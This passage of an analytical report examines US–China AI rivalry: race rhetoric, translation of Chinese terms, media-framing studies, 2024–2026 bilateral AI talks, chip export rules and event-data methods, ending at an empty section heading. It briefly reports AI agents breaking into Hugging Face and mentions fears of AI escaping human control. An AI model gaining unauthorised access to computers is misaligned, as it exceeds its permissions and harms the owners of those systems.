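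Recent Chinese documents focus more on the economy. According to Transformer, the government's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, boost growth and cope with demographic problems. In the five-year plan released in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. In People's Daily, the party's newspaper, China's main economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Many countries can benefit from such technologies at once, though steam power also helped Britain build an empire.

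Some Chinese scholars reject the idea of a race altogether. In *Beyond the AI Race*, an essay from Tsinghua University, Xiao makes three objections. AI depends on supply chains, researchers and open-source software that cross borders, so one side's gain isn't simply the other's loss. A race rewards speed over safety and makes it politically hard to share information about risks. It also makes each side see even the other's precautions as hostile. Xiao considers lack of trust the main obstacle to cooperation, and proposes small steps such as joint exercises on AI accidents. The essay is in English, so it may be aimed more at American readers than at Chinese officials.

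Anyone comparing the two countries' language also depends on translators. Three Chinese words are especially important:

| Word | Usual translation | Other uses |
|---|---|---|
| 竞争 (jìngzhēng) | Competition | Rivalry between shops or job applicants |
| 竞赛 (jìngsài) | Contest or race | School maths competitions, but also the standard term for an arms race |
| 博弈 (bóyì) | Game, rivalry or strategic contest | Game theory |

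Xi used the first word in 2018. A translator who rendered it as "race" would make him sound more like Burgum. One translator might render 博弈 between two countries as a "rivalry" and another as a "game". An English keyword search for "rivalry" would count only the first translation.

Chinese has no words for "a" and "the", so the 2017 plan's goal for 2030 can mean that China should become *the* world's main centre of AI innovation or *a* major one. Transformer describes the goal as becoming "a world leader", while *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) says China claims it will be the "world leader in AI" by 2030. Only one country can be the main centre, so the stronger translation makes it sound as if China can succeed only if other countries fail.

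The usual Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, translates more directly as "general-purpose AI", so it can suggest a tool with many applications as easily as a machine that matches people at everything. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, began their search for Chinese statements about extreme risks with this term. They found experts in both countries who feared that AI could escape human control. But they looked for statements that acknowledged such risks, so we can't tell from their collection how common the fear is.

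### How do researchers count arms race language?

In 2020, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published CSET's *Mainframes*, a study of how often news articles describe AI as a competition. Ghosh and Loustaunau (2021), in *RheFrameDetect*, explain how annotators coded the data and then try to automate the work. The method has five steps:

1. Choose a corpus, or body of text. CSET used more than 4,000 English-language articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs, published between 2012 and 2019.
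2. Define a category. An article contains the "competition frame" if it presents work on AI as a contest, whether the rivals are countries or businesses.
3. Write a guide with examples, and have people mark where the frame appears.
4. Give some of the articles to a second person, and check how often the two agree. For this project, two people independently coded 10% of the documents.
5. If there are too many articles to read, train a model on the marked ones.

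One sentence in the guide is "China is outpacing other countries in the development of 5G today." It doesn't mention AI, and it could describe a race or mean only that China is building mobile networks faster. The guide counts it as a race because outpacing others implies a gain relative to them. CSET also classified the purpose of each use as motivation, explanation or critique. A senator who said this sentence to get more funding would be using it as motivation, and a reporter who wrote it would probably be using it as explanation. Neither use would show how the speaker felt about China.

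The guide's rules are sensible for measuring competition but not hostility, because they can exclude the more hostile of two sentences. The guide counts a statement that the Chinese company iFlyTek often beats Facebook in speech-processing competitions. It excludes one about a company "besieged" by an American campaign to ban its equipment, because only one side is acting.

CSET found that the number of articles with the frame grew after 2012, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. Most uses were explanations. The Americans most associated with using the frame to motivate came from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department. This fits Transformer's account of who promoted the race, but the trend is based on little data. Ghosh and Loustaunau report that only 293 articles from the three outlets contained the frame, including one from Foreign Affairs.

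Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, then searched 7.9 million articles from American sources published between 2012 and 2020. Of these, 125,567 mentioned AI. To find the competition frame, a computer looked for terms such as "arms race" and "rivalry" within 20 characters of a mention of AI. It also searched for three other themes:

| Frame | Articles |
|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 |
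| AI taking people's jobs | 688 |
| AI creating great wealth | 670 |
| Killer robots | 480 |

Competition was the most common of the four, but it appeared in only 1.4% of articles about AI. Much of that talk was about business. AI companies made up 36% of the organisations mentioned in those articles, compared with 17% for the US government and 1.4% for foreign governments. PR Newswire, which distributes companies' press releases, published 380 of the 1,702 articles.

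The search probably missed many articles. Imbrie and colleagues read a sample of 250 and found six that used one of the four frames but hadn't been counted. If the same proportion holds for the roughly 122,000 articles in which the computer found no frame, the search missed about 2,900, nearly as many as the 3,207 it found. Because the sample was small, the number missed could be anywhere from about 1,000 to 6,000.

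Human annotators also found the competition frame far more often than the keyword search did. They found it in 6.5% of the LexisNexis articles discussing AI that Ghosh and Loustaunau describe, nearly five times the rate in *Contending Frames*, which also used LexisNexis. The samples and years were different, so the difference in method may not explain the whole gap.

High agreement between annotators can be misleading when a frame is rare. If two people each marked 7% of paragraphs at random, they would still agree on 87% of them, mostly because neither had marked them. The annotators agreed on 97% of articles, which is clearly better than chance. They agreed on 87% of paragraphs, but only about 7% of paragraphs contained the frame, so this agreement could be no better than chance if the figure is a simple percentage. However, a model trained on these annotations found 87% of the marked paragraphs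 in articles it hadn't seen. That would be very unlikely if people had marked them at random, so the agreement figure may be some other statistic.

The models were much worse at judging whole articles. One of the two best found only a quarter of the articles that contained the frame, and half of the articles it selected did not contain it. Today's language models may do better, but researchers would still have to check their results against human judgements.

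Other researchers have looked at different kinds of text:

- Schiff, in *Looking through a policy window*, analysed 63 US government documents on AI strategy from 2016 to 2020 and found minimal attention to events or indicators that drew attention to social and ethical concerns.
- *Is technology governance changing* compares about five million public tweets about AI with messages from members of Congress between 2017 and early 2021. It sorts them into economic, geopolitical and ethical frames to test whether the public influences what politicians talk about.
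- Stone, in *International AI Narratives Research*, studied 300,000 words from politicians, companies, campaigners and others in the EU, Britain and the United States. Race and war metaphors were among the four dominant ways of talking about AI.

CSET's counts end in 2020, before ChatGPT, and cover only English. For Chinese media, CSET's *Chinese Reaction to Fall 2019 U.S. AI-Related Initiatives* used keyword searches on Google, Baidu and WeChat. Such searches are good for finding examples, but researchers can't calculate how common a phrase is without a fixed set of articles. They could measure this by coding every People's Daily article about AI since 2017 in the original Chinese, and a set of American articles by the same rules.

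### Does talk of a race create one?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned that race rhetoric could encourage corner-cutting and increase the risk of conflict. But they accepted that the rhetoric reflected real changes, such as companies competing for researchers and China announcing ambitious goals.

Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). In a passage quoted by *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he says the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and remains one in important respects. He argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that almost everyone promoting the stronger versions of this one is in the West. Rendall and colleagues agree that China isn't obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They add that both countries are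 less secretive about AI than the superpowers were about nuclear weapons, and that the United States has repeatedly loosened its restrictions on chips.

Others think the race is real. A Hoover Institution essay (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one between about five companies and one between the two superpowers. On the Brookings podcast, R. David Edelman, a former Obama official, said that race talk in the United States was often used to justify policies after the fact. But he thought the race was more "baked into the dynamic" in China, where it was a political and economic imperative. Kyle Chan, another guest, thought that China took AI very seriously but cared more about using it throughout the economy than about reaching AGI.

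These views conflict less than they seem to, because "the AI race" can mean competition over AI in general or a race to superintelligence. The two countries clearly compete over AI in general. The evidence includes the 2017 plan and Xi's speech. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also cites a Chinese investment of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in AI and robotics, and reports that China had warned leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States. The evidence that both governments are racing to superintelligence is much weaker.

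China's published plans don't mention superintelligence, but a government with a secret project would leave that project out of its plans, just as the United States didn't announce the Manhattan Project. Computing power is harder to hide, so Transformer's report that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise it is better evidence. Transformer also compares the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese company Zhipu AI has raised with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. But Zhipu is only one company, and larger Chinese ones such as Alibaba can fund research from their own profits.

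The agreement among sceptics is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the sceptics are not independent of one another. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* both quote him.

Rhetoric could start a race even if nobody's enmity changed. In the two-lab example from the first section, each lab is careful only if it thinks there is at least a 44% chance that its rival will be careful too. Suppose Chinese officials put this chance at 50%, then hear American leaders promise global dominance and lower it to 40%. They would now rush instead of being careful. Americans who expected this reaction would rush too, and they would seem to have been right about China.

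Americans have raced before against rivals who weren't racing. *Are you really in a race?* describes how they rushed to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, although Germany had decided in 1942 against a comparable project. They later rushed to build long-range missiles, although the Soviet Union had decided in 1958 against a large build-up. In both cases, the mistaken belief that the rival was racing came from poor information as well as rhetoric. Because these two cases were chosen for their false beliefs, they don't show how often such beliefs are true.

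There is little direct evidence for AI. One piece is a single remark made at a conference in Shanghai when Trump's AI Action Plan came out. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who attended, told Transformer that a Chinese participant said the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who were advocating safety guardrails. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 experiment, reading that the United States should stay ahead of China had no clear effect on Americans' support for cooperation.

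A stronger test would compare Chinese policy before and after prominent American statements. But these statements often come with new chip restrictions or military spending, and China may be responding to those.

### What does race talk reveal about the speaker?

Companies can profit from talk of a race. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, ran a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the site, according to Transformer. In its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to argue for faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not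 to burden developers with European-style rules.

Nvidia and Anthropic both invoke competition with China, but they draw opposite conclusions. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wants tighter restrictions. Each company's position suits its business, which makes its statements hard to interpret. Both may still be sincere, since someone who fears China may also profit from saying so.

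Suppose that half of all technology executives have high enmity towards China, and that 90% of those talk about a race. If 80% of the others do too, because it helps them win contracts or avoid regulation, then hearing an executive talk about a race should raise the estimated chance that they have high enmity only from 50% to 53%. Race talk is therefore weak evidence of high enmity. Politicians have similar incentives, since many voters like to hear that their country will win.

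China's Communist Party manages official speech centrally, so officials may use the same approved phrases however much enmity they feel. A change in those phrases could reveal a change in policy, but not how the people repeating them feel. The greater amount of talk about an AI race in America therefore doesn't show that Americans are more hostile.

Researchers could learn more by coding what each statement is about instead of whether it mentions a race. Three statements by Americans show the difference:

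| Statement | What it is about | What it might measure |
|---|---|---|
| The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI is that China "wins global dominance". | How bad a rival's success would be | Enmity |
| Altman reportedly said that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project". | What the rival is doing | Distrust |
| Bessent said that the United States should keep its lead. | The speaker's own side | The wish to win |

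Andreessen's statement comes closest to expressing enmity but still doesn't give a value for e. The size of a risk depends on both its likelihood and its severity. He made the claim in an essay opposing AI safety regulation, so he may simply think an AI disaster is unlikely.

Statements that go against the speaker's interests are better evidence of what the speaker believes. If Nvidia asked the government to stop it from selling chips to China, greed would be a poor explanation for the request. If a senator told an audience of China hawks that he could accept China winning the AI race safely, he would probably mean it.

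## What have Washington and Beijing done with and against each other over AI?

Governments' actions are a useful check on their leaders' words. Since 2024, the United States and China have held official talks on AI and promised to warn each other about serious accidents. Over the same period, each has restricted the other's access to something it needs, such as advanced chips or rare earths (metals used in magnets and electronics).

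| Date | With each other | Against each other |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials discuss AI risks in Geneva | |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi agree that humans must control nuclear weapons | |
| January 2025 | | The US publishes a rule sorting countries into tiers for AI chip exports, but never enforces it |
| 2025 | | China restricts rare-earth exports in response to US tariffs |
| October 2025 | Trump and Xi agree on a trade truce in Busan, and both sides promise to cooperate on AI | |
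| By May 2026 | | The White House accuses Chinese entities of stealing technology, and China stops Meta from buying an AI product |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to launch a dialogue on AI | |
| September 2026 | Officials hold the first session, and the presidents agree in Washington to create a channel for AI incidents | |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen | The US restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, and China threatens countermeasures |

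### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The Geneva meeting was the first between the two governments on AI. The nuclear statement followed six months later. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe it as a clear red line, though they think a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems would be unrealistic. Apart from the promise in Busan, little else happened until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that he and Xi agreed during the visit to launch an intergovernmental dialogue.

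The first session took place that September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A Taiwanese report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, names the chairs as He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary. Putting economic officials in charge is convenient because they already meet regularly, but it ties the AI talks to tariff disputes. If the trade truce lapses on 10 January 2027, the AI talks could stop too, even if the dangers of AI haven't changed.

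Later in September, Trump and Xi met in Washington. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they agreed to create the incident channel and hold an AI dialogue in November.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement. They also still have to decide how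 much human participation is enough. For example, an officer who spent a minute approving a list of 500 targets picked by an AI would be involved but would hardly have made the decisions.

### Did the November dialogue take place?

The Shenzhen summit was separate from the AI dialogue, though the two overlapped. On 10 November, Bessent said the summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent and He both attended the presidents' meeting, AiF's *Раскрыты имена чиновников, сопровождавших Трампа на встрече с Си Цзиньпином* reports. But on 24 November, five days after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session of the dialogue as scheduled for that month. UDN had reported that both governments had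 confirmed 27 November as the date.

Whether that session took place, and who attended, is unconfirmed. A day or two without an announcement would be little evidence that it didn't happen, because officials don't always announce meetings at once. For example, the two countries' working group on farm trade met on 23 and 24 November, and China's commerce ministry announced it on the 25th, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026).

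There is no evidence that the incident channel is operating yet either. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes only an agreement in principle to explore a way of sharing information about serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

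Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel would first need each government to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. He said the two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese company instead, Beijing might have taken it for an American attack.

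A warning helps only if the other side believes it. A government that launched a deliberate cyberattack could use the same channel to call it an accident. A warning would therefore be more convincing if it arrived before the victim noticed anything, so companies would have to detect and report incidents quickly.

### Two accounts of the same agreements

American and Chinese officials describe what they agreed in different terms:

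| 2026 summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors | An intergovernmental dialogue, with both countries working together so that AI serves human progress |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, plus a channel for incidents | A dialogue on AI as part of a stable relationship, with the United Nations as the main forum for global rules |
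| Shenzhen, November | Humans must take part in major military decisions | Both countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control |

American officials mostly talk about specific dangers. In September, Bessent mentioned AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Chinese officials talk more about the relationship between the two countries. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman calls the AI talks integral to a relationship built on respect, fairness and reciprocity. China may therefore be more willing to suspend the talks in protest at something unrelated, such as American policy on Taiwan.

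The two sides may also want the dialogue for opposite reasons. China presents it as one route towards global governance of AI. Trump has said he opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI, so he may like a bilateral dialogue partly because it isn't global.

The American name for the talks can mislead. Trump prefers "super intelligence", or SI, to "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. His officials now use SI for AI in general, not just for systems far more capable than people. References to superintelligence in American documents therefore jump in 2026 for a reason unrelated to a race to build it.

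At the end of the Washington summit, Trump also set a limit on cooperation. He said the United States was ahead by at least a year, perhaps two, and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He cited the American lead, not Chinese malice or carelessness, so the remark is better evidence of a wish to win than of distrust. It is compatible with the incident channel, since a government can report an accident without revealing how the system works. Exchanging test methods is harder to reconcile with it, because a test for a dangerous ability can reveal what a developer has learned about producing that ability.

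China's official account of the Shenzhen meeting reported that Xi had called for closer coordination on AI safety. It didn't mention the main dispute, American restrictions on chips, although the United States had announced new ones three days before the meeting.

### Chips, rare earths and copying

A supplier already needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. The most advanced chip it can sell them with a licence is Nvidia's H200, according to Bessent. He said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to develop its own chips. But a Chinese company could still rent chips in another country's data centre. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had previously advised that export rules didn't cover providing computing power, since nothing is shipped to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government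 Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

BIS changed this with a rule that it released on 16 November. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes how it works:

- A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters in China. The rule also covers Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as Iran.
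- "Large" means a total processing performance above 12 million. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100 or H200 chips, which works out at 16,000 per chip.
- The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that are linked.
- Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence whoever the customer is, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the shipments.

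The rule also covers chips that are already installed. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre will need a licence to start renting that much power to a Chinese company, and that those already doing so have 90 days to get one.

The exceptions give some indication of the rule's purpose. Chinese companies can still rent smaller amounts of computing power, and the rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos to customers. A government that mainly wanted to damage China's economy would have little reason to allow this. The exceptions fit better with an attempt to preserve the American lead in advanced AI, or to limit what China's military can do with it, though the rule doesn't show which of these matters more.

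The timing of the rule on remote access to GPUs may have more to do with American politics than with China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that people were predicting Congress would intensely scrutinize how the administration handled chip exports. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi.

WilmerHale infers that American officials were also divided over whether to issue the rule, because BIS announced that it was written at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent, who runs the Treasury and leads the AI dialogue with China, therefore also oversaw the new restrictions on it. He may see no contradiction, since he has argued that a technological lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

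China has imposed restrictions too. Its rare-earth controls were a response to American tariffs and affect many industries, so they are only loosely connected to AI. China's decision to stop Meta from buying an AI agent tool with Chinese founders is more relevant because, like American chip controls, it kept a useful technology from a rival. Beijing then threatened countermeasures over the remote-access rule.

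Which side appears to be retaliating depends on where the record starts. The rare-earth controls and the threat were both responses to American moves, which could suggest that China retaliates more than it attacks. American officials would say their own restrictions respond to China's military ambitions and its theft of technology.

Shortly before the Beijing summit, the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology. Developers can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing any files through distillation, which involves asking the model a huge number of questions and training their own model on its answers. A record of conduct should treat the accusation as an American act and the copying as an allegation until there is public evidence for it. Even proven copying would be poor evidence of hostility, since a company that is behind has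 a commercial reason to copy.

### What can unofficial talks reveal about governments?

Scholars, former officials and retired officers from the two countries also meet without representing their governments, in what diplomats call Track II dialogue. Tsinghua's CISS and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security since October 2019, according to Xiao and colleagues. The two institutions have also produced a joint glossary of AI terms that gives American and Chinese definitions side by side.

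China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), an essay by Yaqi Li, argues that joint research on AI governance intensified while official cooperation collapsed. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's main order on AI safety, and the next month the United States refused to sign a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris. Researchers continued to work together, and Li points out that private foundations paid for the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, so neither government could end them by cutting a budget. Other examples in the essay include the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities with 88 signatories from 11 countries, and a workshop at Fudan University in Shanghai in March 2026.

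These examples show that joint work continued, but not that it grew, because Li does not compare the number of events before and after 2025. One of his examples suggests that the pace was steady at best. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading researchers from both countries, have held five sessions since October 2023, three in the 15 months before Trump's return and two afterwards. A count of joint papers and meetings per year would be a better test.

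Li also concedes that the research rarely reaches policymakers. In the United States, the people who attend these dialogues mostly work in separate circles from those who advise Congress on competition with China. In China, the research institutes are closer to the state, which gives them more influence but makes it harder to know whether their researchers are speaking for themselves.

Friendly meetings are weak evidence of how much enmity a government holds. The people who attend probably already favour cooperation, and a dialogue doesn't need many of them. If 1,000 Americans worked on policy towards China and only 5% wanted to cooperate on AI safety, those 50 people could easily fill the 20 American seats at a 40-person meeting.

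Beijing could probably have stopped CISS from taking part in the dialogues, so seven years of meetings suggest that it tolerates them or finds them useful. The meetings can also show which proposals are acceptable enough for Chinese experts to make in public. In their June report, Xiao and colleagues suggested extending the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems. Five months later, Bessent announced an agreement along those lines. The researchers may have influenced it, or they may only have known what their government would accept.

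### Building confidence or buying time?

On a hopeful reading, the official talks are a first confidence-building measure, a small step that gives each side some experience of the other keeping its word. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks dialogue could serve this purpose and help both governments understand the risks. But he thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the two governments can achieve, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks a conversation about risks is the most realistic short-term goal.

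On a more sceptical reading, both governments could be content with talks that never produce anything, because talking requires little of them and gives them time. China can develop its own chips while it negotiates, and the United States can look responsible while it keeps its lead.

None of the agreements so far would slow either country's AI development, so even a government with very high enmity toward the other could accept them. It would still want to avoid a war started by a malfunction and to keep biological weapons away from terrorists. The agreements show that the two countries share some fears, but they are not evidence that either would mind the other's success any less.

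If China was talking in order to hold off new restrictions, that strategy failed with the remote-access rule. China went ahead with the summit anyway. It may value the relationship for other reasons, or it may expect to gain from delay despite the new rule.

The Geneva precedent favours the sceptics, since more than two years passed after that first meeting before the two governments held another formal dialogue on AI. But the incident channel's slow start is weaker evidence than it may seem. The Board of Trade that Trump and Xi agreed to create in May 2026 took six months to hold its first meeting, on 13 November, even though trade officials had far more practice at working together. By late November, only two months had passed since the two leaders agreed on the incident channel.

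Sun Chenghao of CISS thinks a key measure of success is whether the presidents' agreements become working arrangements. For the incident channel, that would mean named staff, a published threshold and laws requiring companies to report incidents. The first real incident would reveal more, especially if a government had to admit to its rival that one of its leading companies had lost control of a system.

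## What do event data show about US–China relations in technology?

A list of events chosen by hand, like the one in the previous section, depends on what its compiler noticed and considered important. Political scientists try to avoid this problem by using event data, which are records of who did what to whom, taken from news reports and scored on a scale from conflict to cooperation. With enough records, they can compare one month with another, or American conduct with Chinese conduct.

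### How does a news report become a number?

Suppose a newspaper reports that the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips on 16 November 2026. Researchers, or their software, turn this into a number in four steps:

1. They pick out the actor (the Commerce Department), the action (restricting access to chips), the target (Chinese companies) and the date.
2. They match the actor and the target to countries and roles, so that "the Commerce Department" and "Washington" both count as the US government.
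3. They give the action a code from a standard list. A widely used one, CAMEO, has 20 broad categories, such as consulting or threatening, and 143 narrower ones.
4. They look up the code's score on the Goldstein scale, which the political scientist Joshua Goldstein published in 1992. It runs from −10 (extreme conflict) to +10 (extreme cooperation).

Fan, Wo and Xiang (2025), in *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization*, gave most of this work to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that can search the web. It looked for the major political events between every pair of countries in each year from 1950 to 2024, then coded and scored them. For the United States and China in 2024, it recorded seven:

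| Event | Score |
|---|---|
| Defence chiefs agree to resume military communications | +4.5 |
| Talks on managing military incidents at sea resume | +4.0 |
| US Secretary of State Antony Blinken visits China | +3.0 |
| US raises tariffs on $18 billion of Chinese goods | −6.5 |
| US sanctions Chinese firms that supply Russia's arms industry | −7.0 |
| US adds 42 Chinese companies to its Entity List, which restricts what they can buy | −7.0 |
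| China holds large military exercises around Taiwan | −8.0 |

The average is −2.4.

Older software relies on dictionaries of phrases, so it would recognise "threw weight behind" as diplomatic cooperation only if someone had added that phrase. *Creating Custom Event Data Without Dictionaries* (Halterman, Schrodt and colleagues, 2023) cites a test on protests and violence in Nigeria. For five types of event, a dictionary-based dataset contained at most 30% of the events that human readers had found. Dictionaries also handle context poorly, since "rolled into town" means something different for an aid convoy than for a column of tanks. Newer software learns from examples and handles context better, but it tends to find events that aren't there.

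### Where do the data come from?

| Source | Period | Method |
|---|---|---|
| GDELT | US–China events from 1979 | Software codes news from around the world |
| ICEWS | 1996 to March 2023 | Software codes news from around the world |
| POLECAT | From 2018 | A newer, trained model codes news in seven languages |
| Tsinghua University | 1950 to 2025 | Researchers publish monthly scores for China's relations with major powers |

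GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone, is the largest of these. Pang's *GDELT US-China Bilateral Events Database* contains 1,772,126 events extracted from it, running to April 2026. GDELT's coverage becomes continuous only in 2013, according to the database's *Timeline* page, so comparisons with earlier decades are risky.

ICEWS, the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, began as a US government project. According to *PLOVER Event Data Ontology* (Schrodt, 2023), the public ICEWS data end in March 2023, and POLECAT replaced ICEWS the following month. POLECAT draws on more than a thousand news sources (Scarborough, *POLECAT Documentation*).

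Joining ICEWS to POLECAT to cover the years since 2017 could make a change in software look like a change in relations. Halterman and colleagues report that POLECAT often records mobilisations, such as governments sending out police or troops, while ICEWS rarely does. The newer software records a mobilisation even when a report only implies one, for example by describing police breaking up a protest. A joined series could therefore show a surge in mobilisations in April 2023 even if neither country had done anything new.

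### Measuring tension from newspapers

*U.S.-China Tension* (Rogers, Sun and Sun, 2024) calculates the share of articles in seven American newspapers, including The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal, that mention both countries and a contentious issue between them and also contain a phrase indicating tension. It doesn't code individual events. Its searches cover every subject on which the two countries disagree, unlike the searches for arms race framing described earlier.

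The index rises when companies talk more about US–China tension in calls with investors and when Congress considers more bills that the researchers class as anti-China. When the index is high, American firms invest less, especially those with more exposure to the dispute, and they move their supply chains away from China. These associations existed before the 2018 trade war.

Rogers, Sun and Sun then split the index into concrete actions, such as trade barriers, and uncertainty about what would happen next. Both were associated with the effects on firms, but uncertainty mattered more. A company may delay a factory because it can't tell whether a tariff is coming, even if neither government has done anything hostile. The index is therefore useful for predicting investment, but a high reading doesn't necessarily mean either government has become more hostile. For example, it rose over the war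 in Ukraine, which neither country started.

### What do the series show since 2017?

All of these measures that cover 2018 show relations worsening around that time. Fan and colleagues combine each year's events into a score from −1 to +1. The US–China score fell by about 0.26 around the trade war, which is one standard deviation among pairs of major economies and equal to 2.6 points on the Goldstein scale. They estimate that a permanent improvement of the same size raises trade between two major economies by about 22% in the long run.

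The score changes slowly by design. If the number of events is the same every year, each new year counts for 30% of the score and all earlier years together count for 70%. This suits research on trade, because companies don't rebuild supply chains after one bad summit, but it makes the score a poor measure of relations over a few months.

The US–China Tension index also rose notably over the arrest of a Huawei executive in 2018, the trade disputes of 2018 and 2019, and the two countries' mutual blame for the coronavirus. Of these episodes, only the Huawei arrest clearly concerns a technology company.

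For more recent years, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling U.S. Attitudes Toward China via an Event-Steered Multi-Agent Simulator*, counted the significant events listed by China Briefing, a business publication:

| Year | Significant US–China events |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 47 |
| 2022 | 28 |
| 2023 | 59 |
| 2024 | 34 |
| 2025 | 90 |

The jump in 2025 shows that the two governments were more active, not that they were 2.6 times as hostile. The 90 events include, for example, the 12 May agreement to reduce tariffs.

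### How could researchers isolate technology?

None of the series above covers AI or chips alone. To make one that does, researchers could filter the records in three ways.

Researchers could find technology events by searching for keywords such as "AI" and "semiconductor". This is easy, but it would miss a report that called the same products "dual-use items". They could instead search for relevant actors, such as Nvidia, Huawei and the agencies that license exports. That would catch reports with unusual wording, but it would miss the many records that list only "China" or "United States" as the actor. It would also include unrelated events, because an agency that licenses chips also licenses other goods.

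The third option is to use a language model to classify each report as about AI or not. Zhu and colleagues did something similar for US–China relations in general. They collected more than 30,000 articles from The Guardian that mentioned both countries, under headings that included technology, and used a small model, Qwen3-8B, to discard those it classified as irrelevant to the relationship, which left 14,650. A narrower prompt could select articles about AI, but people would have to read samples of both the accepted and the rejected articles to see how often the model was wrong.

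Filtering event data for technology can't restore events that the original data left out. In the list of seven events for 2024, only two clearly involve technology: the additions to the Entity List and the tariffs, which covered semiconductors among other goods. A technology series based on that list would show two American restrictions, an average of −6.75 and no cooperation. Yet in 2024 the two governments held their first talks on AI and agreed that humans must control nuclear weapons.

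POLECAT has a different gap because Halterman and colleagues remove financial stories and stories mainly about crime before coding the rest. That is sensible for a dataset about political conflict, but it could exclude an article on how an export rule affected Nvidia's share price or on an engineer's trial for stealing chip designs.

Scientific exchange is even harder to measure with event data, because newspapers seldom report that an American and a Chinese researcher have written a paper together. Counts of joint papers are a better measure.

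### Scoring the autumn of 2026

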